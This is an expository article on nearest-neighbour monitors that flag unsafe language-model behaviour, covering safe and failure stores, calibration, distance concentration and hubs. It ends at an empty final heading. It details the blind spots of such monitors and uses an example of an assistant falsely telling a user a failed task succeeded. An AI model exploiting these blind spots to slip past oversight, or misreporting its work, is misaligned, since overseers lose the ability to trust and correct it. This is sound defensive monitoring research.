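# Limits of Nearest-Neighbour Similarity for Detecting Novel AI Failures

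## How a stored-example lookup flags unsafe behaviour

Developers often run a monitor beside a large language model, a second program that reads the prompts and replies and raises an alarm when something looks unsafe. One simple design is nearest-neighbour comparison. The monitor stores past examples, each converted into a list of numbers, and converts every new conversation in the same way. It then finds the closest stored examples and uses their distance from the new conversation to determine whether to raise an alarm. Part of the method's appeal for AI safety is that it might catch failures nobody has recorded yet. A conversation unlike anything known to be acceptable may deserve a second look even if nobody could have predicted what would be wrong with it.

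Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trace the idea to a 1969 definition of outliers as samples that "appear to deviate markedly" from the rest. They point out that this definition doesn't specify the space in which to measure the deviation, which distance to use, or how much deviation counts as marked. The designers of a stored-example monitor have to choose all three before it can flag anything.

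### Turning a conversation into a vector

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a vector, called its activation or hidden state. A text of $T$ tokens run through $L$ layers, with $D$ numbers per vector, produces a block of $L \times T \times D$ numbers (notation from Wang, Isola and Cheung, 2026, *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*). A lookup needs a single vector of fixed length for each conversation. This vector is the representation, and whoever builds the lookup has to choose how to derive it from the block.

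The usual choice is to take one layer, often the last, and then either keep the last token's vector or average over all the tokens:

$$\bar h_{\text{last}} = h_T, \qquad \bar h_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t .$$

Using the last vector and using an average both have drawbacks. Most language models that generate text are causal, meaning that the vector at each position depends only on that token and the ones before it. Only the last vector draws on the whole input, as *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) notes, while an average mixes in vectors that each cover only the beginning of the text. But the last vector is used to predict the next token, and *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) points out that it was not trained to summarise a sentence. The same paper lists ways round this: prompting the model to compress the text into a single word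 and reading the vector at the end of that prompt, retraining the model to produce summaries, or reading an earlier layer. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) favours an earlier layer because the final one can become too specialised in next-token prediction.

Monitors differ in small details of how they compute their vectors, so two built on the same model and the same examples can easily store quite different ones. For example, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) averages each layer's output over the last eight tokens of the prompt. These outputs are raw except at the final layer, where the software returns a normalised version.

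A designer can also use a separate text encoder, a model whose only job is to produce such vectors. *Text and Code Embeddings by Contrastive Pre-Training* (2022) adds an end marker to the text and uses the encoder's last-layer vector at that marker as the representation. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they are opposite.

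### Why nearness should mean similar content

For a text encoder, the expectation rests on how people train it. *Understanding the Influence of Synthetic Data for Text Embedders* (2025) sets out the standard "contrastive" loss. Each training instance contains a text $s$, a text $s^+$ that matches it and a text $s^-$ that does not, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(s,\,s^+)}}{e^{\cos(s,\,s^+)} + e^{\cos(s,\,s^-)}},$$

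where the cosines are those of the encoder's vectors. If both texts are equally similar to $s$, the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. With a cosine of 0.9 to the match and 0.1 to the mismatch, it drops to 0.37. Training lowers this number over a great many instances, which draws matching texts together and pushes mismatched ones apart.

The case for using raw activations is weaker. Wang and colleagues observe that developers do not optimise generative models to make their hidden states useful as embeddings. The hope is that a model cannot predict text well without representing what the text is about, so similar content should produce similar internal states.

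In either case the similarity is based on content, and the loss above contains no term for safety. For example, an assistant might try to add an item to a to-do list and get an error. In one conversation it reports the error, and in another it tells the user that the item is on the list. The two conversations may share nearly every word. The distance between their representations depends on whether the encoder's training rewarded separating them.

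### The lookup, step by step

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, describe the procedure for images. The steps carry over to text unchanged:

1. Run every reference example $x_i$ through the encoder $\phi$.
2. Divide each resulting vector by its own length, $z_i = \phi(x_i)/\lVert\phi(x_i)\rVert_2$, so that all of them lie on a sphere of radius 1.
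3. Store $z_1, \dots, z_n$. This happens once.
4. Encode and normalise the new case to get $z^*$, compute its distance to every stored vector, and sort the stored vectors from nearest to farthest.
5. Take the distance to the $k$-th in that order, the k-nearest-neighbour distance, and compare it with a threshold $\tau$:

$$r_k(z^*) = \lVert z^* - z_{(k)} \rVert_2, \qquad \text{alarm if } r_k(z^*) > \tau .$$

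Step 2 scales every vector to length 1, so only direction affects the comparison. For these vectors, $\lVert a-b\rVert_2^2 = 2(1-\cos(a,b))$, so straight-line distance and cosine similarity rank the neighbours in the same order. Straight-line distances range from 0 to 2.

The simplest version sets $k=1$. Dietterich (2024), in *AI in Open Worlds*, defines this score as the minimum distance from the query to the data, and adds that averaging over the $k$ nearest points makes it more robust. One reason to use more than one neighbour is that the reference data may contain abnormal examples. Salehi and colleagues distinguish novelty detection, which assumes that every reference example is normal, from anomaly detection, which allows for a few abnormal ones. Records of supposedly safe conversations probably fit the second case. If the store contains one unnoticed failure, then with $k=1$ every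 repetition of that failure has a distance near zero and passes, whereas with $k=5$ the store would need to contain five such examples. However, the larger $k$ also makes a legitimate but rare kind of conversation look distant if only three examples of it are stored.

Setting the threshold takes only reference data. Sun and colleagues choose it so that a high fraction of that data, say 95%, passes. The designer needs no examples of what the monitor is supposed to catch, which makes the method attractive for failures nobody has seen. Without such examples, however, the calibration sets the false-alarm rate on data like the reference data but cannot estimate the share of failures the monitor will catch.

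The designer has to calibrate the threshold on examples outside the store, because a stored example lies at distance zero from itself. With 10,000 such outside examples and a target of 1% false alarms, the threshold is the distance that 100 of them exceed. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) split their reference set in half to avoid this self-comparison.

### Safe store and failure store

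The procedure above assumes a safe store, which holds representations of acceptable behaviour, so suspicion grows with distance. A designer can instead use a failure store, which holds representations of recorded unsafe behaviour, and flag a new case when it is close to them, that is, when $r_k(z^*) < \tau$. Computer security uses both approaches. *Open-World Network Intrusion Detection* describes misuse detection, which matches network traffic to the signatures of known attacks, and anomaly detection, which compares traffic with a benign baseline.

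Ganguly and colleagues store only acceptable prompts, which they encode and normalise, and treat anything that deviates significantly from them as a potential threat. Their score is more elaborate than a single distance, but it is also computed from nearest neighbours. They argue that an adversarial prompt has to depart from the patterns of ordinary language to work, and so should land away from ordinary prompts.

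Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, build a failure store. It holds 13,811 English prompts that try to make a model misbehave (most such prompts are "jailbreaks", attempts to talk a model out of its safety training). For a new query $x$ with normalised representation $f(x)$, the score is the highest cosine similarity to any stored prompt $c$ in the collection $C$,

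$$s(x) = \max_{c \in C} f(x)^{\top} c ,$$

and the monitor blocks the query if $s(x) \geq \tau$. Here the premise is that malicious intent forms a connected region of the space, so that a new attack falls near old ones. To pick $\tau$, they search for the value that catches the most unsafe prompts while wrongly flagging at most 1% of safe ones. Lowering the threshold raises both rates together, so the search ends at the lowest value the safe prompts permit. A failure store can therefore take its threshold from safe data as well, although it can do nothing without recorded failures to put in it.

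A two-dimensional example shows how the two designs can give different results for the same case. Two safe examples lie at $(1, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$, and one recorded failure lies at $(-1, 0)$. All three have length 1. A new case arrives at $(0, 1)$, and both monitors use $k=1$ and a cut-off of 0.5. The nearest safe example is $(0.8, 0.6)$, at a distance of $\sqrt{0.8^2 + 0.4^2} \approx 0.89$, which exceeds 0.5, so the safe store raises an alarm. The failure store raises an alarm only when a recorded failure is within the cut-off. The recorded failure is $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.41$ away, so the failure store does not raise an alarm.

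The cut-off of 0.5 is only for illustration. The two safe examples lie 0.63 apart, so a designer who held each one out in turn would have to set the safe store's threshold above 0.63 to let them pass. The new case, at 0.89, could still exceed that threshold and be flagged. However, the two-dimensional example makes the method look better than it is, because in the long vectors that language models produce, the differences between distances tend to become small relative to the distances themselves, an effect known as distance concentration.

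Some monitors keep safe and unsafe examples in one collection and classify a new case by a vote among its nearest neighbours. *SALLIE* (2026) computes the share of malicious examples among the $k$ nearest neighbours at each of several layers, then averages the shares. Such a vote uses distance only to pick the neighbours and ignores how far away they are. In the example above, the nearest neighbour of $(0,1)$ is safe, so with $k=1$ the share is zero and the case passes, although nothing in the store resembles it much. Pooling the two stores can therefore discard the distance from safe examples, which a separate safe store would have used to flag a failure unlike anything on record.

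### Three kinds of novel failure

A novel failure is unsafe behaviour of a kind absent from the examples the monitor was built on, so whether a failure is novel depends on those examples. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, make use of this by training their own monitors on deliberately restricted data, so that familiar failures such as jailbreaks count as novel for those monitors. The representation of a novel failure may be far from every stored example, close to safe examples, or close to a recorded failure of another kind. The table adds these possibilities to the same two-dimensional example, along with a harmless but unusual case.

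| New case | Position | Distance to nearest safe example | Distance to recorded failure | Safe store | Failure store |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel failure, far from everything | (0, 1) | 0.89 | 1.41 | alarm | silent |
| Novel failure, close to safe examples | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.28 | 1.98 | silent | silent |
| Novel failure, close to a recorded failure | (−0.96, 0.28) | 1.79 | 0.28 | alarm | alarm |
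| Harmless but unusual | (0, −1) | 1.41 | 1.41 | false alarm | silent |

Only a store of safe examples can catch a failure that is far from every stored example, because it flags behaviour unlike the examples it contains. A store of known failures has no nearby example to match, and widening its radius enough to reach the new failure would also flag any other behaviour within that radius.

Both designs miss a failure that lies close to safe examples, and tuning does not help. A safe store would need a threshold below 0.28 to flag the case at $(0.96, 0.28)$. It would then also flag either of the two safe examples if that example arrived as a new case and only the other were stored, since they lie 0.63 apart. The to-do list lie may well be such a failure. Any remedy would have to come from a representation that separates these failures from safe examples, or from a different kind of monitor.

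A failure store is meant to catch failures close to recorded ones. In the table, the safe store also flags such a failure, but only because the recorded failure is far from the safe examples. If the recorded failure were among safe examples, a safe store would miss new failures close to it. The failure store would still flag them, but it would also flag safe behaviour nearby.

### Unusual and unsafe

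Most deployed monitors, such as guard models and probes, learn a boundary between labelled groups instead of measuring distance to stored examples. A guard model is a classifier trained on conversations labelled safe or unsafe, and it outputs the probability that a new conversation is unsafe. A probe is a much smaller classifier that takes the language model's internal representation as input. A linear probe has one weight for each number in that representation, and its score is the weighted sum. A linear probe with weights $(-1, 0)$ separates the examples above, scoring the safe ones −1 and −0.8 and the failure +1. The new case at $(0, 1)$ scores 0. Without normalisation, a case ten times further out in the same direction would also score 0, because the probe gives no weight to the direction in which the case is unusual.

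According to Feng and colleagues, a guard model is used to answer "is this safe?", while an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is used to answer "is this something I've seen before?" OOD inputs come from a different source than the reference data. A safe-store lookup is one such detector. Another uses the Mahalanobis distance instead of searching stored examples. This is the distance from the centre of the data, with each direction scaled by how much the data vary along it.

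In the paper's to-do list example, every function call in the training data succeeds and the label is "safe", so a guard model may learn to treat function calls as harmless in general. Then a call fails, the assistant claims that it worked, and the guard model lets the conversation through. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector can flag the conversation because the training data has no error messages like the one it contains. This flag is useful, but it is triggered by the error rather than the false claim, and an honest report of the same error would presumably look just as unfamiliar to the detector.

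An alarm from a store of safe examples means that the flagged case is unlike the records, and a person or another program still has to work out whether anything is wrong. Harmless but unusual cases are common enough that Feng and colleagues include a test set of them, made up of acceptable conversations machine-translated into Swahili. After review, developers can add such cases to the reference data so that they no longer count as unusual. Ganguly and colleagues, by contrast, include off-topic queries in the harmful class, along with adversarial prompts and toxic content, so flagging some harmless but unusual prompts counts as a correct detection.

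### Measuring a monitor

Whatever the design, the monitor gives each case $x$ a score $S(x)$ that is higher for more suspect cases. For a safe store the score can be the distance $r_k$, and for a failure store the highest similarity. The false positive rate is the share of safe cases wrongly flagged, and recall is the share of unsafe cases that the monitor flags. Each depends on the threshold, so a recall figure means little unless the false positive rate comes with it. Feng and colleagues first choose a threshold $t_\alpha$ that a fraction $\alpha$ of ordinary safe conversations exceeds, and then measure recall at that threshold:

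$$P_{\text{safe}}\big(S(x) > t_\alpha\big) = \alpha, \qquad R_\alpha = P_{\text{unsafe}}\big(S(x) > t_\alpha\big).$$

The main setting is $\alpha = 0.01$. The safe conversations used for calibration resemble the training data, so the 1% rate is not guaranteed for unfamiliar kinds of safe conversations.

AUROC does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. If two unsafe cases score 0.9 and 0.4 and two safe cases score 0.5 and 0.1, the unsafe case scores higher in three of the four pairings, so AUROC is 0.75. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

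A monitor with a high AUROC can still be useless. Suppose one in ten safe cases scores above every unsafe case, and the rest score below every unsafe case. The AUROC is 0.9, but at a threshold that only 1% of safe cases exceed, recall is zero.

The literature on images often uses "false positive" in the opposite sense. Sun and colleagues treat "normal" as the positive result, so their false positive rate is the share of novel inputs that pass as normal when the detector accepts 95% of normal inputs. Ganguly and colleagues use almost the same name for the share of safe prompts flagged when the monitor catches 95% of harmful ones. A value of 20% therefore means that the detector misses one novel input in five in the image paper, but that the monitor flags one safe prompt in five in the language-model paper.

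## What high dimensionality does to nearest neighbours

When vectors have only two numbers each, one stored example can easily be seven times as far from a new case as another. In a large language model's representations, which have thousands of numbers per vector, the farthest stored example may be only a few per cent farther away than the nearest. How much this distance concentration harms a monitor depends on which failures it is meant to catch and how it uses the distances.

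### The theorem and its converse

The classic result dates from 1999, when Beyer, Goldstein, Ramakrishnan and Shaft published *When Is "Nearest Neighbor" Meaningful?* Giannella (2009), in *New Instability Results for High Dimensional Nearest Neighbor Search*, restates it as follows. Suppose a store holds $n$ points, all independent draws from one distribution in $d$ dimensions, and let $D_i$ be the distance from a query to the $i$-th of them. If $n$ stays fixed and

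$$\lim_{d\to\infty} \operatorname{Var}\!\left[\frac{D_1}{\mathbb{E}[D_1]}\right] = 0,$$

then for every $\varepsilon > 0$, however small,

$$\lim_{d\to\infty} P\Big(\max_i D_i \le (1+\varepsilon)\,\min_i D_i\Big) = 1 .$$

The condition is that the variance of the distances, after they are divided by their average, shrinks to zero as the number of dimensions grows. If it holds, the farthest point is eventually less than 1% farther away than the nearest, then less than 0.1%, and so on.

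The proof starts by dividing every distance by the average, which leaves the ratio of farthest to nearest unchanged. The rescaled distances have mean 1 and a variance $v_d$ that goes to zero. Chebyshev's inequality bounds the probability that a quantity is far from its mean. Here it implies that a single rescaled distance falls outside the interval from $1-\delta$ to $1+\delta$ with probability at most $v_d/\delta^2$. The probability that any of the $n$ distances falls outside is at most $n v_d/\delta^2$, which also goes to zero. When all of them lie inside, the ratio is at most $(1+\delta)/(1-\delta)$, which equals $1+\varepsilon$ if we choose $\delta = \varepsilon/(2+\varepsilon)$.

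The relative variance shrinks because a squared distance is a sum with one term per coordinate. If the coordinates are independent and vary by similar amounts, the mean and variance of the sum both grow in proportion to $d$. The standard deviation then grows as $\sqrt d$, so its ratio to the mean falls as $1/\sqrt d$.

Durrant and Kabán proved a converse in 2009. *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* (Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni, 2025) uses it in the form that distances do not concentrate if their relative variance does not tend to zero. Giannella credits Hsu and Chen with a similar proof for a fixed number of points. Together, the two directions make the relative variance the right quantity to look at, and a developer can estimate it from a sample of distances. But both directions describe a limit as the dimension grows, while a given model has one vector length,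 so how strongly its distances concentrate can be found only by measuring them.

Enlarging the store is not a practical solution. Giannella shows that, for data that fill a $d$-dimensional unit cube without their density peaking too sharply anywhere, distances still concentrate if the store grows with $d$ more slowly than exponentially. The effect no longer holds once the store exceeds $[4(1+\varepsilon)]^d$ points. For $d = 4{,}096$, even $4^d$ has more than 2,400 digits.

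Relative contrast measures how well distances separate near points from far ones, but researchers define it in two ways. *The Curse Revisited* (Vandaele, Kang and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the largest distance divided by the smallest, minus 1, so zero means no contrast. *On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search* (He, Kumar and Chang, 2012) uses the average distance divided by the smallest, so 1 means no contrast.

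### Ten thousand points in 4,096 dimensions

Suppose a safe store holds 10,000 vectors of $d = 4{,}096$ numbers each, and every number, including those in the new case $q$, is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. *GICDM* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2026), a paper on evaluating image generators, states that the squared length of such a vector has mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2d}$, and that two such vectors are almost perpendicular. The squared length here is therefore 4,096 give or take 91, so nearly every point lies about 64 from the centre.

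The squared distance from the query to a stored point $Y$ is

$$\lVert Y-q\rVert^2 = \lVert Y\rVert^2 + \lVert q\rVert^2 - 2\,Y\!\cdot q .$$

For a typical query, with squared length 4,096, the squared distance to a stored point averages $4{,}096 + 4{,}096 = 8{,}192$. The stored point's squared length contributes 8,192 to the variance and the inner product contributes 16,384, for a total of 24,576 and a standard deviation of about 157. The distance itself therefore averages 90.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.87.

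The extremes of 10,000 draws from a bell curve lie a little under four standard deviations from the mean. The nearest stored point is therefore about 87.2 away and the farthest about 93.8, or 8% farther. The relative contrast is 0.08 by the first definition and 1.04 by the second. The second-nearest point is typically about 0.2 farther than the nearest, so a small change to the query can easily swap their order. With a hundred times as many stored examples, the nearest would still be about 86.3 away.

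The effect is milder but still visible in 50 dimensions. *Lower Bounds on Performance of Metric Tree Indexing Schemes* (Pestov, 2008) uses 10,000 random points from a 50-dimensional cube. The median distance from a query to its nearest neighbour was 1.97 and the average distance between two points was 2.87, which gives a relative contrast of 1.46 by the second definition.

### A failure in one direction

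Suppose a failure shifts one coordinate by five standard deviations and leaves the other 4,095 unchanged. A linear probe with all its weight on that coordinate scores safe cases around 0 and failures around 5, each with a standard deviation of 1. Its AUROC is $\Phi(5/\sqrt2) \approx 0.9998$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Its recall is 99.6% at a false positive rate of 1%.

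For the safe store, the shift changes the squared distance to a stored point $Y$ by

$$(q_1 + 5 - Y_1)^2 - (q_1 - Y_1)^2 = 25 + 10\,(q_1 - Y_1),$$

which averages 25. Whether the monitor can detect this depends on how much the nearest squared distance varies from one ordinary query to the next. Part of that variation comes from the query's own length, which moves its distances to all stored points up or down together and contributes a standard deviation of about 86. How close the closest of the 10,000 points happens to come contributes about 46 more. Combined, they give $\sqrt{86^2 + 46^2} \approx 98$. A failure and a safe case each vary by roughly this amount, so

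$$\text{AUROC} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{25}{\sqrt2 \times 98}\right) \approx \Phi(0.18) \approx 0.57 .$$

This estimate treats the nearest squared distances as normally distributed, which is close enough here. It also ignores two effects. A shifted case may have a different nearest neighbour, which lowers the average increase from 25 to about 24, and the random term in the formula above widens the spread slightly. The AUROC is still 0.57 with both included.

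At a false positive rate of 1%, the safe store catches about 2% of these failures, twice as many as random flagging would. The shift would have to be about 15 standard deviations for the store to catch 50%.

The usual lookup also divides each vector by its length, which in this example removes the little signal that was left, because the signal of 25 came entirely from length. Independent normal vectors point in all directions equally often, so a query's typical distance to the stored examples is the same whichever way it points, and the AUROC drops to 0.5.

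A failure store does no better. Suppose it holds 10,000 recorded failures with the same shift. A new failure with that shift is closer to them than a safe case is, but again only by about 25 in squared distance, so the AUROC is again about 0.57. A novel failure that shifts a different coordinate is farther from them than a safe case is, by about 25 in squared distance, so it would be scored as slightly less suspect than ordinary safe behaviour.

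Someone had to choose the right coordinate for the probe in this example, and nobody has that advantage with a novel failure. The probe would detect a shift in any other coordinate no better than the stores do. Still, the example shows that a low AUROC from a lookup is not evidence that the representation lacks the information.

### Failures that a safe store can still detect

The theorem concerns the distances from one query to different stored points. Detecting novelty with a store of safe examples requires comparing distances across queries, to see whether a new query is farther from its nearest example than safe cases usually are. Concentration of distances can make this comparison easier.

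Pestov's *On the geometry of similarity search* calls a query unstable if more than half of the stored points lie within $1+\varepsilon$ times the distance to the nearest one. It traces this instability to concentration of measure, a property of many high-dimensional spaces. In such a space, any quantity that changes no faster than position does is nearly constant. The distance from a query to the nearest stored point is such a quantity, because moving the query by one unit changes that distance by at most one unit. Almost all ordinary queries are therefore almost the same distance from their nearest stored point.

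In the example above, that distance is 87.2, give or take about 0.6, so a modest rise would stand out. A failure that shifts every coordinate by half a standard deviation adds 1,024 to the squared distance, about ten times the ordinary variation, so a search of the safe store would catch practically all such failures. The total displacement is 32 units, compared with 5 in the earlier case, but no single coordinate would look unusual. Searching over raw distances works well for failures that affect the representation broadly but badly for those confined to a few directions.

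Monitors that classify by a vote among the nearest neighbours lose this benefit. If the nearest hundred examples are all about equally far away, noise largely determines the outcome.

### Clustered and noisy data

Real conversations are not independent draws from one bell curve, and many of them cluster by topic or language. Ting and Zhu (2021), in *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel*, summarise the exceptions that Beyer and his co-authors allowed for. It is still meaningful to look for an exact match, or for the members of the query's own cluster if the clusters are well separated, even though those members are all at nearly the same distance from the query. If the query belongs to no cluster, looking for its nearest neighbour is not meaningful.

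A novel failure far from every stored example is such a query. A detector can still use a store of safe examples to flag the failure if it is farther from all the clusters than their members are from one another.

Vandaele and colleagues challenge the assumption that low contrast makes neighbours meaningless. They treat each observed vector as a true position plus independent noise in every coordinate, and ask how often noise changes which of two stored points is closer to the query. Let $x$ be the true position of the query, $y$ that of the stored point that is really closer, and $z$ that of the other. For long vectors, the probability that $y$ still comes out closer is approximately $\Phi(\zeta)$, with

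$$\zeta = \frac{\lVert x-z\rVert^2 - \lVert x-y\rVert^2}{\sqrt{2d(\mu_4 + 3\sigma^4) + 8\sigma^2 A}}, \qquad A = \lVert x-y\rVert^2 + \lVert x-z\rVert^2 - (x-y)\cdot(x-z),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $\mu_4$ its fourth moment (3 for standard normal noise). The numerator is the true difference in squared distance. The noise contributes a term to the denominator that grows as $\sqrt d$. If the true difference grows faster than $\sqrt d$, the probability tends to 1, and if it grows more slowly, the probability tends to one half. The amount of noise affects how quickly the limit arrives, but not which of the two limits it is.

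If the noise is standard normal in 4,096 dimensions, $y$ has the same true position as the query, and $z$'s true position is five units away, then $\zeta = 25/222 \approx 0.11$, and $y$ appears closer to the query than $z$ only 54% of the time. For $y$ to appear closer 95% of the time, the true separation would have to be about 19 units.

They tested the prediction by placing $x$ and $y$ at the same true position and letting the squared distance to $z$ grow with $d$ at several rates, over 5,000 repetitions with random noise. Relative contrast fell towards zero whenever the squared distance grew more slowly than $d$. But when it grew faster than $\sqrt d$, the correct neighbour was closer increasingly often as $d$ rose. Low relative contrast alone therefore does not show that a lookup returns the wrong neighbours.

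The result also doesn't guarantee that a nearest-neighbour search returns the right neighbours. Longer vectors help only if the added coordinates capture enough real differences between cases, and coordinates unrelated to the distinction of interest add noise. Vandaele and colleagues admit that their conditions are hard to check in practice, because nobody observes the true positions.

Compressing the vectors before comparing them does not necessarily recover a lost signal. In tests of six common dimension-reduction methods on noisy points along a line, performance rose with vector length $d$ where the true differences grew faster than $\sqrt d$ and fell where they grew more slowly. The exception was a small neural network, which had trouble converging on long vectors. Using 100 points instead of 25 delayed the decline for three of the methods, including principal component analysis (PCA),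 which keeps the directions of greatest variance.

### Intrinsic dimension

Another reply to the theorem is that what matters is the data's intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which the data vary, rather than the length of the vector. Because the coordinates of real data are correlated, the intrinsic dimension can be far smaller than the length.

For normally distributed data this is easy to quantify. If the variance along the $j$-th independent direction is $\lambda_j$, the relative variance of squared distances between random pairs is the same as for

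$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

independent coordinates of equal variance. Suppose that 50 of 4,096 directions have variance 1 and the rest have variance 0.001. Then $d_{\text{eff}}$ is about 58, and distances between these long vectors spread out much as they would between vectors of 58 numbers.

If the safe store from the worked example had only 50 independent coordinates, the same shift of five standard deviations in one of them would give an AUROC of roughly 0.9 instead of 0.57.

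He and colleagues measured contrast on four image datasets of 95,000 vectors each. They defined effective dimension as the number of directions needed to preserve 85% of the variance, which differs from $d_{\text{eff}}$ but serves the same purpose.

| Image representation | Vector length | Effective dimension | Average distance ÷ nearest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local features (sift) | 128 | 40 | 4.23 |
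| Whole-scene features (gist) | 384 | 71 | 1.78 |
| Colour histograms | 1,382 | 22 | 4.81 |
| Counts of local features | 10,000 | 71 | 1.66 |

The colour histograms have more than ten times as many dimensions as the sift vectors and slightly better contrast. Vectors of 384 independent normal coordinates in a store of the same size would have a contrast of about 1.16, well below the 1.78 of the gist vectors.

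Nielsen and colleagues measured distances between text fragments in five language models. They took 50,000 fragments of 20 words or punctuation marks from each of three corpora and represented each fragment by its last-token vector at the last layer. In all five models, there was a gap between zero and the smallest distances. For Pythia, an open model, every distance between fragments from a corpus of books was above 15, and only two were below 20. However, the distances were less tightly concentrated than those between vectors with independent normal coordinates. The worked examples are therefore probably too pessimistic for such models, though the distances still concentrate to some degree.

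Even when intrinsic dimension is low, a nearest-neighbour lookup can miss failures that lie along weak directions. In the example with 50 strong directions, one of the weak directions has a standard deviation of about 0.03. A failure that shifts it by five standard deviations is extreme for that direction, but adds only 0.025 to a squared distance that averages about 108 between random pairs. The lookup cannot detect the failure unless the distance measure rescales the directions first.

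### Why some stored examples become hubs

High dimensionality also makes some stored examples turn up as neighbours far too often. The k-occurrence $N_k(x)$ of a point $x$ is the number of other points that have $x$ among their $k$ nearest neighbours. Each of the $n$ points has $k$ neighbours, so the k-occurrences add up to $nk$ and their average is $k$. Most points stay fairly close to that average in low dimensions, but in high dimensions a few points, called hubs, have large k-occurrences, and many others, called antihubs, have a k-occurrence of zero. Researchers usually measure this imbalance by the skewness of the k-occurrences, which is zero for a symmetric distribution.

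Salvy and colleagues explain the effect geometrically for normally distributed data. In high dimensions, two random vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the squared distance between them is roughly the sum of their squared lengths. A stored point slightly closer to the centre than the rest is therefore slightly closer to every query. Because distances vary so little in high dimensions, this small difference is enough to make the point a nearest neighbour of many queries.

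Suppose 10,000 new queries each retrieve their ten nearest points from the store of 10,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions. Stored points then appear in ten lists on average, but a point of exactly average squared length appears in only about one. A point whose squared length is two standard deviations below average appears in about 80 to 90, and one two standard deviations above average appears in almost none. Deleting the hubs does not help, because the next most central points take their place.

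High dimensionality alone does not produce hubs. When Salvy and colleagues sampled points evenly from a sphere in 32 dimensions, no hubs appeared, since no point on the sphere is more central than another. Like earlier work, they attribute hubs to differences in density. A point's nearest neighbours tend to lie on the side where the data are denser, so points in dense regions appear in more than their share of nearest-neighbour lists. Dividing every vector by its length puts the data on a sphere but does not spread them evenly over it, so real data keep some of their hubs. A bigger sample does not remove them either. Hubs grow more pronounced as the data's intrinsic dimension rises, regardless of how many coordinates the vectors have.

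### What hubs do in each kind of store

In a safe store, a hub is an example of acceptable behaviour that lies relatively close to almost everything, including failures. The designer sets the threshold using safe cases that are also close to the hub, so part of the effect cancels out. A failure can still pass, though, because it lies close to a hub it has nothing in common with. An antihub causes the opposite error. If the only stored examples of a rare but legitimate kind of conversation are antihubs, a new conversation of that kind may not be close enough to any stored example and may set off a false alarm.

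In a more extreme version of the first problem, a failure whose representation fell at the centre of the normal data would score as safer than any safe case. In 4,096 dimensions, the centre is about 64 from a typical stored point, whereas an ordinary safe case is about 87 from its nearest neighbour. Yet the store contains nothing within 60 units of the centre. Salvy and colleagues show something similar with two sets of points on spheres of different sizes, which do not overlap. In high dimensions, every standard nearest-neighbour measure they tried misclassified some points from one set as belonging to the other. Dividing each representation by its length removes the empty region around the centre.

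In a failure store, a hub is a recorded failure that lies relatively close to many unrelated safe conversations and sets off false alarms on them. A designer who has to keep the false positive rate at 1% would then tighten the threshold for the whole store, which lowers recall on every other kind of failure. An antihub takes up space but contributes little, because it is seldom the closest example to a new case. When neighbours vote on a label, hubs count in more votes than other examples do, whatever their own label.

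### Hubs in language models

Nielsen and colleagues counted hubs in the five language models, defining a hub as a point that is among the ten nearest neighbours of at least 100 others. They found two kinds of hub, only one of which matters for a lookup.

The first arises when a model predicts the next token. The model compares the vector for the text so far with a vector for each token in its vocabulary and turns the results into probabilities. If the distance to a token is 1 minus its probability, the distances can concentrate only if the model gives all tokens nearly equal probability, and trained models don't do that. Hubs still appeared, and they were common tokens such as "the", commas and line breaks. On Pile10k, a varied collection of texts, Pythia's top prediction was right 39% of the time when it was a hub and 28% of the time when it was not, so removing these hubs would make the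 model worse.

The hubs had no such justification when one text was compared with another, as happens in a lookup. One of Pythia's most frequent hubs was a fragment of a citation about packing boxes, and hubs tended to appear among the neighbours of largely unrelated texts. The table gives the counts for Pile10k, before and after dividing each vector by its length. The shares are the proportion of the 500,000 neighbour places (ten for each of 50,000 fragments) that hubs occupied, calculated from the published averages.

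| Model | Hubs, original vectors | Share of places | Hubs, normalised vectors | Share of places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 404 | 14.8% | 156 | 4.3% |
| Mistral | 292 | 11.9% | 201 | 6.1% |
| Opt | 181 | 5.9% | 180 | 5.8% |
| Llama | 85 | 2.2% | 34 | 0.8% |
| Olmo | 41 | 1.0% | 41 | 1.0% |

In the worst case, fewer than 1% of the fragments fill about 15% of the nearest-neighbour places. This distortion is noticeable, but most neighbours are still not hubs, and the problem is small for two of the models. The five models date from 2022 to 2024, and the count used 20-word fragments rather than whole conversations, so a developer would have to repeat it on their own store.

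Pythia's developers also published versions of the model from different stages of training. The vectors have the same number of dimensions in every version, but Nielsen and colleagues found no hubs among the original vectors after 512 training steps, 77 after 4,000, 484 after 64,000 and 404 in the fully trained model. The hubs must therefore come from how training arranges the representations.

Hubs also occur in image encoders. Salvy and colleagues found them in the encoders that researchers currently use to evaluate generated images, and report that DINOv3, a recent encoder with vectors of 4,096 numbers, is heavily affected. With its predecessor DINOv2 and a set of bedroom pictures, the worst hub among the generated images appeared in the neighbourhoods of 64 real images.

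### Correcting for hubs

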